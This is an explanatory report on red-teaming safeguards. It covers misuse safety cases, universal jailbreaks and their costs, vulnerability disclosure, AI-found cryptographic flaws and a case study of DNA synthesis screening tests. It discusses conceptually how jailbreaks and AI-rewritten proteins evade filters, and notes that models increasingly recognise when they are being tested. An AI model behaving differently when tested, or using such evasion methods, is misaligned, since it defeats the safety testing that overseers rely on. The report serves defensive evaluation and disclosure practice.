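A *safety case* connects figures like these to a decision about whether to release a product. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. If a model lacks a dangerous ability, the argument can rest on that. Otherwise, the argument has to show that the safeguards are good enough.

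*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* works through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The top claim is that the model doesn't add more than a stated amount of expected harm. It rests on smaller claims, for example that the test requests resemble those a real attacker would make and that the red team is more skilled than the novices it stands in for. A critic can then dispute a particular claim instead of arguing about whether the model is "safe".

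The evidence starts with a curve for each red-team member, showing how many harmful requests they got answered over time. Graders score each answer from 0 for useless to 1 for as helpful as the unguarded model's. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their recorded total. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines how much time to add.

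The developer then estimates how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates R with the guarded model and again with no model, and the difference is the risk the model adds. (The paper's formula for the second case uses the success curve for an unguarded model, apparently by mistake.)

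In the calculation, safeguards delay success. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and can use three a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards 60 times takes another 40 days, the novice doesn't reach the same chance of success until day 60, and one who gives up after 50 days never reaches it. A universal jailbreak that works immediately would remove nearly all of the 40-day delay.

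The paper therefore simulates what would happen if one appeared after release. With example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because novices still needed time to do the rest of the work. A developer that always responds within one month by repairing the safeguard or restricting access would keep the risk below the limit. This reasoning fails if an attacker needs only a few answers and can act on them within days, and the paper leaves that problem open.

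The paper calls its calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. It acknowledges that some of the assumptions are false, but argues that developers can choose cautious values. That is reasonable, but a developer who wants to release a model can instead adjust a, D or f(t) until the calculated risk falls below the limit. A reviewer should therefore ask where each input came from and which ones would reverse the decision if they were wrong.

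As partial evidence that the model would behave the same way after release, the paper argued that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Models have since become much better at recognising tests, so a developer writing a safety case today would need stronger evidence that its model will behave the same way after release.

### What can make the cost fall

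The cost to break is less stable for AI models than for safes. A burglar who learns how to open a TL-15 safe still has to bring tools and spend time on each one, but once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others may be able to copy it for almost nothing. FAR.AI's figures measure the cost of the first discovery, which most attackers may never have to bear.

Littlewood and colleagues observed in 1993 that some computer weaknesses, once found, allow many more breaches with little effort, so breaches come in clusters. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports a recent case in which a published jailbreak for one AI model worked unchanged on its replacement, so anyone with access to the new model could use it. A tester who had measured only the time and money needed to invent a new attack would have greatly overestimated what attackers needed to spend.

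Attackers can also share the cost before anyone finds a jailbreak. If 50 people would each spend $300, none of them could afford a $14,000 search alone, but together they have $15,000. In the invented example, the 80 people with budgets between $1,000 and $9,999 have at least $80,000 between them. To pool it, they would have to find and trust one another, and a table of individual budgets doesn't show whether they can.

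A report should state how much time and money it takes to find a hole and, separately, to use it afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating system partly covers use, since Ferreira lists ease of deployment among its criteria. Before measuring how hard a hole is to find, the red team should search for public techniques and try them, as the UK institute's expert did with the system that took 10 minutes to break. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* recommends continuing the search after release and including social media and black markets. A developer can also offer a bounty, as Anthropic has, to learn how much money persuades people to report what they find.

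The time and money needed to break a safeguard can depend as much on the tester as on the model. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break might take a novice weeks, or the novice might never succeed. Standards for rating safes deal with this by fixing the number of testers, their tools and the size of opening that counts as a success. Red teams could do something similar for AI by having the same people attack each new model alongside an older one. If they took seven hours to break the older model last year and now take two, they have improved, and the new model's figure needs adjusting for that.

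Better and cheaper AI attackers will lower the cost of breaking a safeguard even if the safeguard never changes. Suppose the cost of an automated search fell tenfold each year. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find today would cost $1,400 next year and $140 the year after, less than FAR.AI's limit for the second-weakest model it tested. The real cost could fall faster or slower, and the developer may strengthen the safeguard in the meantime. An estimate of this cost should therefore be dated, like a severity rating, and anyone who relies on it should schedule a new measurement.

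A safeguard that only holds temporarily can still be worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Defenders can use that time to prepare, for example by fixing software before attackers have models that can find its flaws.

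## Repair, retesting and disclosure

A red team's report improves a safeguard only if somebody acts on it. The owner has to choose between a quick patch and a deeper change, and somebody else has to attack the repaired version. Meanwhile, the people who know about the hole have to decide whom to tell.

### Patching the example or removing the cause

Suppose a tester finds that one program on a shared computer opens other people's private files when given an unusually long file name. The owner can make that program reject long names, which might take an afternoon. But the mistake was possible only because the program checks permissions itself, as 200 other programs on the computer do. If the owner instead sends every file request through one small piece of code that checks permissions, a mistake in any of the 201 programs no longer exposes anybody's files. This change might take a year and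 require rewriting some of the programs.

In the 1970s, critics called the reliance on quick repairs "penetrate and patch". One of them was Roger Schell, a US Air Force officer who worked on the Multics tests. Tiger teams broke into a system, its owners repaired the reported holes, and the next team found others. Schell argued that this cycle could never establish that a system was secure, because repairing one hole is no evidence that there are no others. In 1972, the Air Force panel under James Anderson had instead recommended putting the decisions about who may read or change what into a security kernel, a mechanism small enough to analyse and test completely. Ross Anderson's third way out, making the security-critical part so small that designers can find every bug in it, is a later version of the same idea.

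Owners still need patches, even though the critics were right about what patches prove. An attacker can use a known hole immediately, while the redesign may be a year away. For some safeguards no redesign is available, since nobody knows how to build a language model whose refusals depend on a small part that people can check completely.

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, say that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. To target the class, the developer has to know why the attack worked, so a red team's report should explain the cause as fully as possible. If a chemistry filter failed because it checks users' questions but not the chatbot's answers, adding more questions to its blocklist won't fix the cause.

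### What a retest must include

A retest starts by repeating the original attack on the version customers will get. If the attack worked half the time before the repair, five failures in a row are fairly good evidence that something has changed, since that would happen by luck only 3% of the time. If the attack rarely worked before the repair, the tester needs to see many more failures in a row.

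The second part is a set of variants, written by people who did not write the fix. Developers who test their own repair will try the variants they had in mind when they designed it. One way to avoid this is to write 100 variants, give the developers 50 and hold back the rest. If the repair stops all 50 of the first set but only 20 of the second, it mostly blocks the particular examples the developers were given. The people who write the variants should know how the repair works, because real attackers will have time to find out. They should also attack the repair itself, which is new and untested. In open-source software, a few per cent of security fixes cause some other problem, and slightly more fail to close the hole completely.

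The third part is a check that legitimate use still works. The chemistry filter would pass the first two parts if it blocked every message that mentioned a chemical. The tester can run the same sample of ordinary questions through the old and new versions and compare the refusals. If the old filter wrongly blocked 50 of 5,000 questions from students and teachers, and the new one blocks 400, the repair seriously harms legitimate use. The repair also may not last, because the vendor will be under pressure to loosen the filter when customers complain.

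The owner should keep the attack and its variants and run them again whenever the product changes, because an update can reopen a hole and a replacement model may have the same weakness as the old one. The commissioner should also include the cost of the retest in the original contract, since there may be no money left for it after the red team delivers its report.

### Does fixing holes one at a time help?

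Each successful repair removes one hole, but this may barely hinder attackers if thousands remain. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that finding and publishing software flaws was worth the effort.

His argument starts with someone who discovers a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the finder tells the software's maker, the maker publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement, and they break into the computers of people who are slow to install the fix. Call the cost of these break-ins C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, there may be no break-ins at all. But with probability p a criminal finds the same flaw and exploits it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and the public phase begins anyway. Telling the maker therefore reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

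p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

For example, if the secret phase does half as much damage as the public one, p has to be above two thirds.

Rescorla then looked for evidence about p in a US government database of software flaws. If finding flaws were using up the supply, people should have found fewer in each program as it aged. He found only weak signs of this. On the assumptions most favourable to flaw-finding, half of a program's flaws would be found in about 2.5 years, but the supply might not have been shrinking at all. With a supply that large, a criminal would be unlikely to find a flaw that someone else had already found.

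In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested whether software becomes more secure with age by studying OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the version that introduced each one. The first version they studied already contained 87 of them. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, too large a drop to put down to chance. A statistical model suggested that people had found about 68% of the old flaws by the end of the period, which would leave roughly 40.

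The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Half of the old OpenBSD flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find, close to Rescorla's most favourable estimate. OpenBSD was also a good case for repair, because its developers were careful and its code hardly changed. At least 61% of the lines in the final version dated from the first. Ozment (2005) had estimated a faster decline in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, but later added a note telling readers to use the slower estimate.

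Neither paper could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports of old flaws would also fall if researchers lost interest in old code, and a rise in reports can mean that people have started to look properly. A count of known flaws is therefore a poor guide to security.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, gives the optimists qualified support. It covers OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. In both, the number of flaws per million lines of code generally fell, though some of that fall is only apparent, because nobody has had time to find all the flaws in the newest versions. The researchers also found that new code wasn't reliably safer than older code had been when it was new. Repairs can slowly clean up old code, but every new feature may bring new holes, so a product that changes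 every month may never benefit.

Rescorla's argument is much weaker against private red-teaming than against publishing flaws in software that users have to update themselves. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can repair it for every user at once without announcing the repair. C_pub is then close to zero, and telling the developer is almost always worthwhile. Rescorla accepted that faster patching would make disclosure more attractive and that secret repairs would change the calculation. He also exempted research into new classes of flaw from his argument, which gives red teams another reason to look for causes.

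### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla had to estimate p indirectly. Two later studies counted how often separate people found the same flaw.

For their RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. All the exploits used zero-day flaws, meaning flaws with no public fix. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of these flaws other people had since found and made public. For *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead searched software makers' records for flaws that at least two different parties had reported.

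| Study | Flaws counted | Share that somebody else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, over 90 days | 0.9% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, over one year | 5.8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, over 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | All the software they studied | 12.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome browser | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox browser | 14% |
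| Herr and colleagues | Android phones | 21.9% |

The figures from Herr and colleagues come from a corrected version. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017), by two of the three researchers, acknowledges mistakes in the first version. That version counted some reports as separate discoveries when they came from the same person or from Google's automatic testing system. Removing these reports lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points.

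In Rescorla's formula, a p of 40% would mean that publishing a flaw is worthwhile only if secret exploitation does at least 1.5 times as much damage as public exploitation. With a p of 12.7%, it would have to do almost seven times as much. But p is meant to be how often criminals or spies find a flaw that a defender already knows about, and neither study measured quite that. As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, RAND counted flaws that became public, while critics of government secrecy worry about foreign agencies that find flaws and also keep them secret.

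Ablon and Bogart give two possible explanations for low overlap. There may be so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case closing one protects users only modestly, or each flaw may be very hard to find. Either way, they advise defenders to assume that somebody will get in and to design the system to limit the damage, rather than relying only on finding flaws. The critics of penetrate and patch wanted something similar.

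When two people find the same flaw, they often find it at nearly the same time. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. Part of the reason may be that nobody can report a flaw again once the maker has fixed it. But Heartbleed, a serious flaw, sat in widely used encryption software for years until two separate teams found it within days of each other. An owner who receives a report should therefore not assume that the finder is the only person who knows about the flaw.

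These rates all predate AI models that search for flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws in almost every program the company tried it on. Such models may raise the overlap, because a company and a criminal using similar models on the same program may well find the same flaws, whereas two human experts with different habits would not. This hasn't been measured, but if it is right, each repair removes more of the flaws that attackers would have found, and each week of delay is more dangerous. Delays are also likely to grow. Anthropic reports that the people who check, rank and repair flaws are struggling to keep up with the number that models find.

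### Why a clean result expires

Anthropic's report also describes a system that became insecure without anybody changing it. The system, HAWK, is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message comes from its stated sender. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). They intended HAWK to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a US competition for new signature standards, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

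Then a Claude model, working with one Anthropic researcher, found an attack that roughly halved HAWK's effective key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

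The attack was still impractical against the larger versions, and nobody had put HAWK into use. Its designers could have restored the original strength by doubling the key size, but small keys and speed were its main attraction. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) calls it very unlikely that HAWK will now become a standard.

The two years of review had shown fairly well what experts could do to HAWK in the time they had, but it is harder to say that the attack was beyond them. According to Cryptography Engineering, it needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a much more thorough use of known tools. There had never been enough people to try every promising combination. One of the AI agents working on HAWK even dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another showed that it worked. A clean result therefore depends on how much skilled attention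 was available during the test, and AI has made that attention much easier to get.

A second Anthropic experiment shows that an attacker can easily stop too early. A researcher asked Claude to improve on the best published attacks on weakened versions of AES, the standard cipher. Claude first reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas, and within about a week Claude had made the best attack on one weakened version 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher is unaffected, but anyone who had accepted the first report would have concluded that a very capable attacker had tried and failed.

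A report of a clean result should therefore list the events that would make the result out of date, such as a change to the safeguard, the publication of a new kind of attack, the release of a much stronger AI model, or a change in who can use the product. If the owner keeps the test set-up, testing the safeguard against a new attacker may be a small burden compared with the harm from a hole that somebody else finds first.

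### Telling the owner, then everyone else

When a client hires a red team, the contract usually settles who receives the findings. It should also let the team warn others who have the same hole, such as the maker of a component that many products use. Someone who finds a hole without being hired has to decide alone whom to tell.

In computer security, the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the owner privately and agrees not to publish it for a limited period, often a few months, while the owner prepares a fix. The deadline matters because an owner who can keep a flaw secret for ever has less reason to repair it. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, part of a US software research institute, has acted as a go-between, passing reports to every affected company and arranging when to publish.

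Publishing a flaw too early can do harm. In RAND's data, skilled developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and a public description would help others do it faster. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it, with demonstration code, on 28 July. That was reasonable because no real messages depended on HAWK. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know how researchers should handle an AI-discovered attack on a cipher people are using, and that governments, companies and academics need to work this out together.

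The decision to publish a detail should depend partly on what defenders could do with it. Users of ordinary software need to know which version is unsafe so they can update it, and other engineers can learn from the cause. Chatbot users can't repair the chatbot, so the exact wording of a jailbreak helps them very little, though it may help attackers a great deal. The finder can still report that a hole existed, how serious it was and how long the repair took. Some details should stay restricted even after a repair, particularly if they would work on other products or help someone make a weapon. For this reason, biosecurity researchers have released sensitive data only to people they have vetted.

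Testers also need legal protection. A hired team has its client's permission, but the client can't authorise attacks on systems that belong to somebody else, such as its cloud provider. The team should therefore get written permission from every owner before it starts. Outsiders rely on a *safe harbour*, a company's promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules, but this promise binds only that company.

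### No safe channel for AI jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who find jailbreaks mostly have neither a private way to report them nor this protection. Asking a chatbot for dangerous material breaks the developer's usage policy, and safe harbours may not apply because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. When they wrote in August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete way to report a jailbreak. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required finders to apply to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants couldn't discuss even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. It was also unclear whether they could warn another developer whose model had the same weakness.

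Barton-Cooper once emailed a different developer evidence of a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. When the researchers Fire and Rokach warned several developers about another universal jailbreak, some never answered and others said that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bounty programmes, according to Futurism.

Both authors have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and FAR.AI tests models for developers. But readers can check the terms of the programmes they describe. Their suggestion that companies ignore reports for fear of creating evidence for lawsuits is more speculative.

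They propose that non-disclosure agreements cover only the full prompts and harmful outputs, so that finders can describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Finders should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers. Anthropic has partly done this for cyberattacks. After the dispute over Fable 5, it opened a channel that anyone can use without signing an agreement. Finders may tell other developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but they are not paid.

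Google says it does not do the same because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers that people use the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that repairs always take so long. They also tried the tools and found that they let a user flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it. Google may be right that a jailbreak is harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw, but that is a reason to allow more time before publication, not to go without a detailed report.

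Finders may soon not have to deal with each company separately. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

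## Worked case: screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can buy DNA by sending a company the sequence of chemical letters they want, which the company then makes and ships. Most orders are for ordinary research and medicine, but some sequences come from dangerous viruses or carry the instructions for a toxin. In 2002 researchers in New York State reported making infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without a natural sample. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, recount how DNA companies came to check their customers' orders.

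*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) describes the usual steps in screening an order. The company checks the customer's identity when they open an account, and the delivery and payment details when they order. Software compares the order with known *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, staff look into the customer and the intended use. *Screening State of Play* (2024) drew a similar outline from 18 interviews with DNA providers and other people in the field. After investigating a match, the company fills or cancels the order.

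A company can still fill an order that produces a match, because vaccine researchers have good reasons to buy material from dangerous viruses. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (2026), recent standards agree that companies should verify every customer's identity and, if an order contains a sequence of concern, also verify that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for it. A red team therefore has to be able to tell whether a company that shipped such a sequence missed it, or noticed it and correctly approved the customer.

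### Who screens, and what the law requires

Much of the industry's screening is voluntary. In November 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to follow a common protocol. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from a US think tank, reports that its members now include start-ups and multinationals in the US, Europe, the UK and China.

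Before admitting applicants, the consortium has tested their software on sample sequences. But *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019) points out that it was hard to decide when a system was "good enough", because each company kept the details of its system private and the US guidance at the time set no performance targets.

Companies that don't screen save money. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so a company may see little benefit in paying even $1.18. If screening does prevent an attack, most of the people who benefit won't be the company's customers.

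As of December 2026, no US law requires every DNA company to screen its orders. Some narrower laws apply to everyone, such as a 2004 statute that makes it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation. The main screening rules apply only to people who spend federal research money. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* told them to buy from companies that screen, but let the companies attest to their own screening. According to IFP, independent red teams later found that some companies that claimed to screen didn't screen well enough.

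The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the new policy. It was published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must use screening systems that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

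NIST will also red-team the screening systems and the suppliers, but only if it has the funding. The policy still doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, and NTI wants Congress to cover them by merging two pending bills. The *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says that the Senate bill would require every company selling to US customers to screen its orders, and would add audits and adversarial testing. In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies and US DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the letter's organisers.

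The UK has published screening guidance, and its government made mandatory screening a priority in 2025, but no mandate was in effect by mid-2026. The proposed EU Biotech Act would introduce screening requirements across the EU, but it had not become law by June 2026. New Zealand has also introduced screening legislation.

National rules can affect companies abroad. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their access to the US market. IFP describes a German company that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

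### The MIT test of 2023

In October 2023 researchers led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether companies would question orders for dangerous material. They placed disguised orders for genetic material from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and genetic material for the toxin ricin. The FBI knew about the experiment, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026).

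Of the 38 providers, 36 shipped material that the researchers thought they should have questioned. Epstein and colleagues report that 12 of the 36 belonged to the consortium. The researchers concluded that nearly all screening practices of the time "failed to reject lightly disguised orders", as quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*.

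The consortium replied that the system had worked as intended. This could be true of a company that recognised the material, looked into the customer and decided the order was legitimate, but not of one whose software flagged nothing.

In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt argues for a stricter standard, under which companies would ship hazardous sequences only to legitimate researchers whose work a biosafety authority has approved. A customer's good reputation wouldn't be enough. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what companies ought to do, and more test orders wouldn't settle that disagreement. A record of whether each company noticed the material and what it asked the customer would show how many shipments were oversights.

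NIST buys pieces of viral genomes to make reference materials for diagnostic tests. According to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, one provider flagged such an order in June 2025 and asked for more information. NIST then tested other providers by sending them the same order. Of twelve orders in total, nine led to follow-up and three went through without any. NIST gives three possible explanations for the orders without follow-up: the provider didn't screen, its screening judged the sequence safe, or it spotted the sequence but recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. Only the first would clearly be a failure, and the shipment alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

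NIST ordered openly for a genuine purpose, so its results aren't comparable with MIT's. Even so, the MIT result is strong evidence that disguised orders could get through at many companies in 2023. A few correct approvals among the 36 wouldn't change that. IFP reports that several unpublished studies involving industry and government support the conclusion that screening is inadequate across the industry. The MIT result is much weaker evidence about any one company today, since companies have had three years to improve and the rules and software have changed.

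### Microsoft's Paraphrase Project

The Paraphrase Project, which Wittmann and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2025, tested only the screening software. It tested whether AI protein-design tools could rewrite a dangerous protein so that the software no longer recognised it. The researchers worked entirely on computers and placed no orders.

Khan and Thorat report that for every protein the researchers tried, at least one screening system missed some of the rewritten versions. The researchers worked with the software's makers on a repair before publishing, and the repaired software flagged 97% of the rewritten versions.

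That 3% may understate an attacker's chances, because attackers can search for versions that the software misses. But a protein that escapes the software may not work, and many attackers would have no safe way to find out. The order would still have to pass the customer checks.

NIST, Microsoft and the DNA company Twist Bioscience tested whether such proteins work, using safe proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The AI tools produced versions whose predicted structure resembled the original's, but these didn't necessarily keep its function, so a similar predicted structure is weak evidence that a protein works. NIST has since measured the activity of more than 30,000 AI-designed versions of enzymes and found that performance varied between AI approaches. Results from 2025 may therefore understate what newer tools can do.

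*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a harder version of the test, which tried four repaired tools on material the repairs hadn't been built for. Two detected the rewritten material reliably with no further changes, and exceeded the US framework's criteria. The other two improved after an upgrade. These results are encouraging, but Horvitz works at Microsoft, which also ran the original project, so a retest by an unconnected team would be useful.

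### Testing the whole ordering process

Besides running screening software, companies check customers and follow up on flagged orders. In 2024 and 2025, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US non-profit partnership of academic, industrial and government members, set out to test all three parts of the safeguard. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes the plan. A team would create customers with different attributes and sequences with different levels of risk, then place orders through companies' normal ordering systems.

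EBRC wanted to identify companies that needed help, find dangerous sequences that screening systems missed, and provide a baseline for measuring progress. It planned to use an anonymised report to brief stakeholders. Mackelprang (2025), EBRC's director for security programmes, wrote in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* that early results would be available soon.

IFP's paper says its authors worked with EBRC on one study and reviewed evidence from two others, carried out in 2023 and 2024. All three remain unpublished, partly to avoid revealing specific weaknesses, so outsiders have only the authors' general statement that the studies found screening inadequate. The authors work at Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for mandatory screening and funded EBRC's test. They may well be right, but readers can't check how many companies the studies covered or how the testers defined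 a failure.

Mackelprang compares stress tests of this kind with two alternatives. In a proficiency test, an assessor openly gives a company a set of sequences and grades the answers. This shows what the company's system can do, but not what its staff do with a real order. In an audit, an outsider examines the company's procedures and records. Of the three methods, only an audit can cover everything, including record-keeping and computer security, but its findings are only as reliable as the records.

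NIST has run a proficiency test every month since August 2025. Each set contains 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are dangerous, 200 are harmless and 600 don't count towards the score. By July 2026 the median provider flagged 96.75% of the dangerous sequences, missing six or seven out of 200. This is far better than the MIT result, but the two tests measured different things. Companies in the monthly test know they are being tested, and nobody has disguised an order to deceive them. Companies that don't screen orders also have little reason to take part, so the median probably excludes them.

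The table compares what each test could establish.

| Test | What it exercised | What a clean result would have supported | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 2023 | Real companies' handling of disguised orders, up to delivery | Most companies like those tested would stop orders like these | Other disguises, other customers and untested companies |
| Paraphrase Project | Screening software only | The software recognises proteins rewritten with the AI tools used | Customer checks, follow-up, and companies that don't use the software |
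| EBRC, 2024–2025 | Software, customer checks and follow-up together | Companies handle a range of suspicious orders well in practice | Companies and kinds of order outside the sample |
| NIST's monthly test | Software and the way a company has set it up | The company can recognise known dangerous sequences | What happens when the customer is lying |

### A shipped order is not a weapon

When an order gets past screening, the safeguard has failed, but the buyer still doesn't have a weapon. After an earlier test, according to Epstein and colleagues, biosecurity professionals pointed out that buying small pieces of DNA is only the start of a complicated process, and that there are many other ways to obtain a pathogen. Turning genetic material into something that could hurt people takes skill, equipment and time, none of which these tests measured.

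As with chatbots, a screening failure adds less danger if the buyer could have got the same thing elsewhere. Esvelt thinks safeguards should focus on access to DNA, because the necessary information is already public. IFP reached a similar view after comparing synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where society could intervene and finding none as promising.

These arguments are good reasons to repair the screening, but they don't show that the 36 shipments were near-disasters. A report on such a test should list the further steps that the test left out.

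### One company and the whole market

A DNA company that passes a red-team test learns something about its own defences, as a bank would, but the public is safer only if dangerous buyers can't easily go to another company. IFP estimates that roughly 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA. The 38 that MIT tested would be about a fifth of them, so the failure rate across the whole market could be higher or lower than 36 in 38.

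Even if all 38 companies had refused the disguised order, a determined buyer might still have found one that would ship it. Suppose 14 of 200 companies would ship such an order. A random sample of 38 would miss all 14 about 5% of the time. If every company in that sample refused, the testers could be fairly confident that fewer than 14 of the 200 would ship the order, but not that none would.

IFP argues that screening is useful even before every company does it, because a buyer who can't tell which companies screen takes a risk with every order. Its paper compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, so car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars were equipped with it.

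A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let s be the chance that an order gets through, and d the chance that a refusal ends the buyer's efforts, because the police step in or the buyer gives up. If the buyer otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is

s / (s + d(1 − s)).

The table assumes that the buyer chooses companies at random, that companies that screen stop 90% of dangerous orders, and that d is 50%. The numbers are invented.

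| Share of companies that screen | Chance that one order gets through | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Going from 20% to 50% reduces the chance of eventual success by 19 percentage points, and going from 50% to 80% reduces it by 27. IFP built its own model with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, and the results showed a similar pattern. Patchy screening achieved almost nothing, and the benefits grew quickly once more than 50% to 60% of companies screened.

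Both calculations depend on the buyer not knowing which companies screen orders. If the buyer can identify one that doesn't, the chance of success is 100% in every row except the last. The calculations also depend on refusals having consequences. If d is zero, a patient buyer always succeeds eventually, so a market-wide test should check whether companies both refuse suspicious orders and report them. Nobody has measured d well, and a buyer who has prepared for years may be much harder to discourage than the table assumes.

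Buyers can also order from abroad. RAND's analysis of policy options for the EU accounts for orders placed outside the EU and for repeated attempts to evade screening, so it doesn't assume that EU rules would close every route.

### Testing without creating the hazard

Testing DNA companies is more dangerous than testing an airport with a dummy bomb. The tester could end up holding dangerous material, or could write a report that helps someone else get it. Testers reduce these risks in several ways.

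Testers make arrangements with the authorities before they start. A company that does its job may report a test order to the FBI, and Mackelprang warns that this could put testers at legal risk and waste agents' time. She wants consistent assurances from the FBI and suggests that the government name an office to deal with testers. EBRC planned to consult US and foreign law enforcement and national security agencies, as well as the DNA companies. The companies can help decide what to test, but they shouldn't learn what the orders will look like or when they will arrive. The result of a mock attack at Y-12 was worthless because guards had seen the plans.

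"The FBI was aware" of a test doesn't necessarily mean that the agency reviewed its safety or agreed to supervise it. Whoever commissions a test should get the arrangement in writing, including who may stop the test and who takes charge of anything that arrives.

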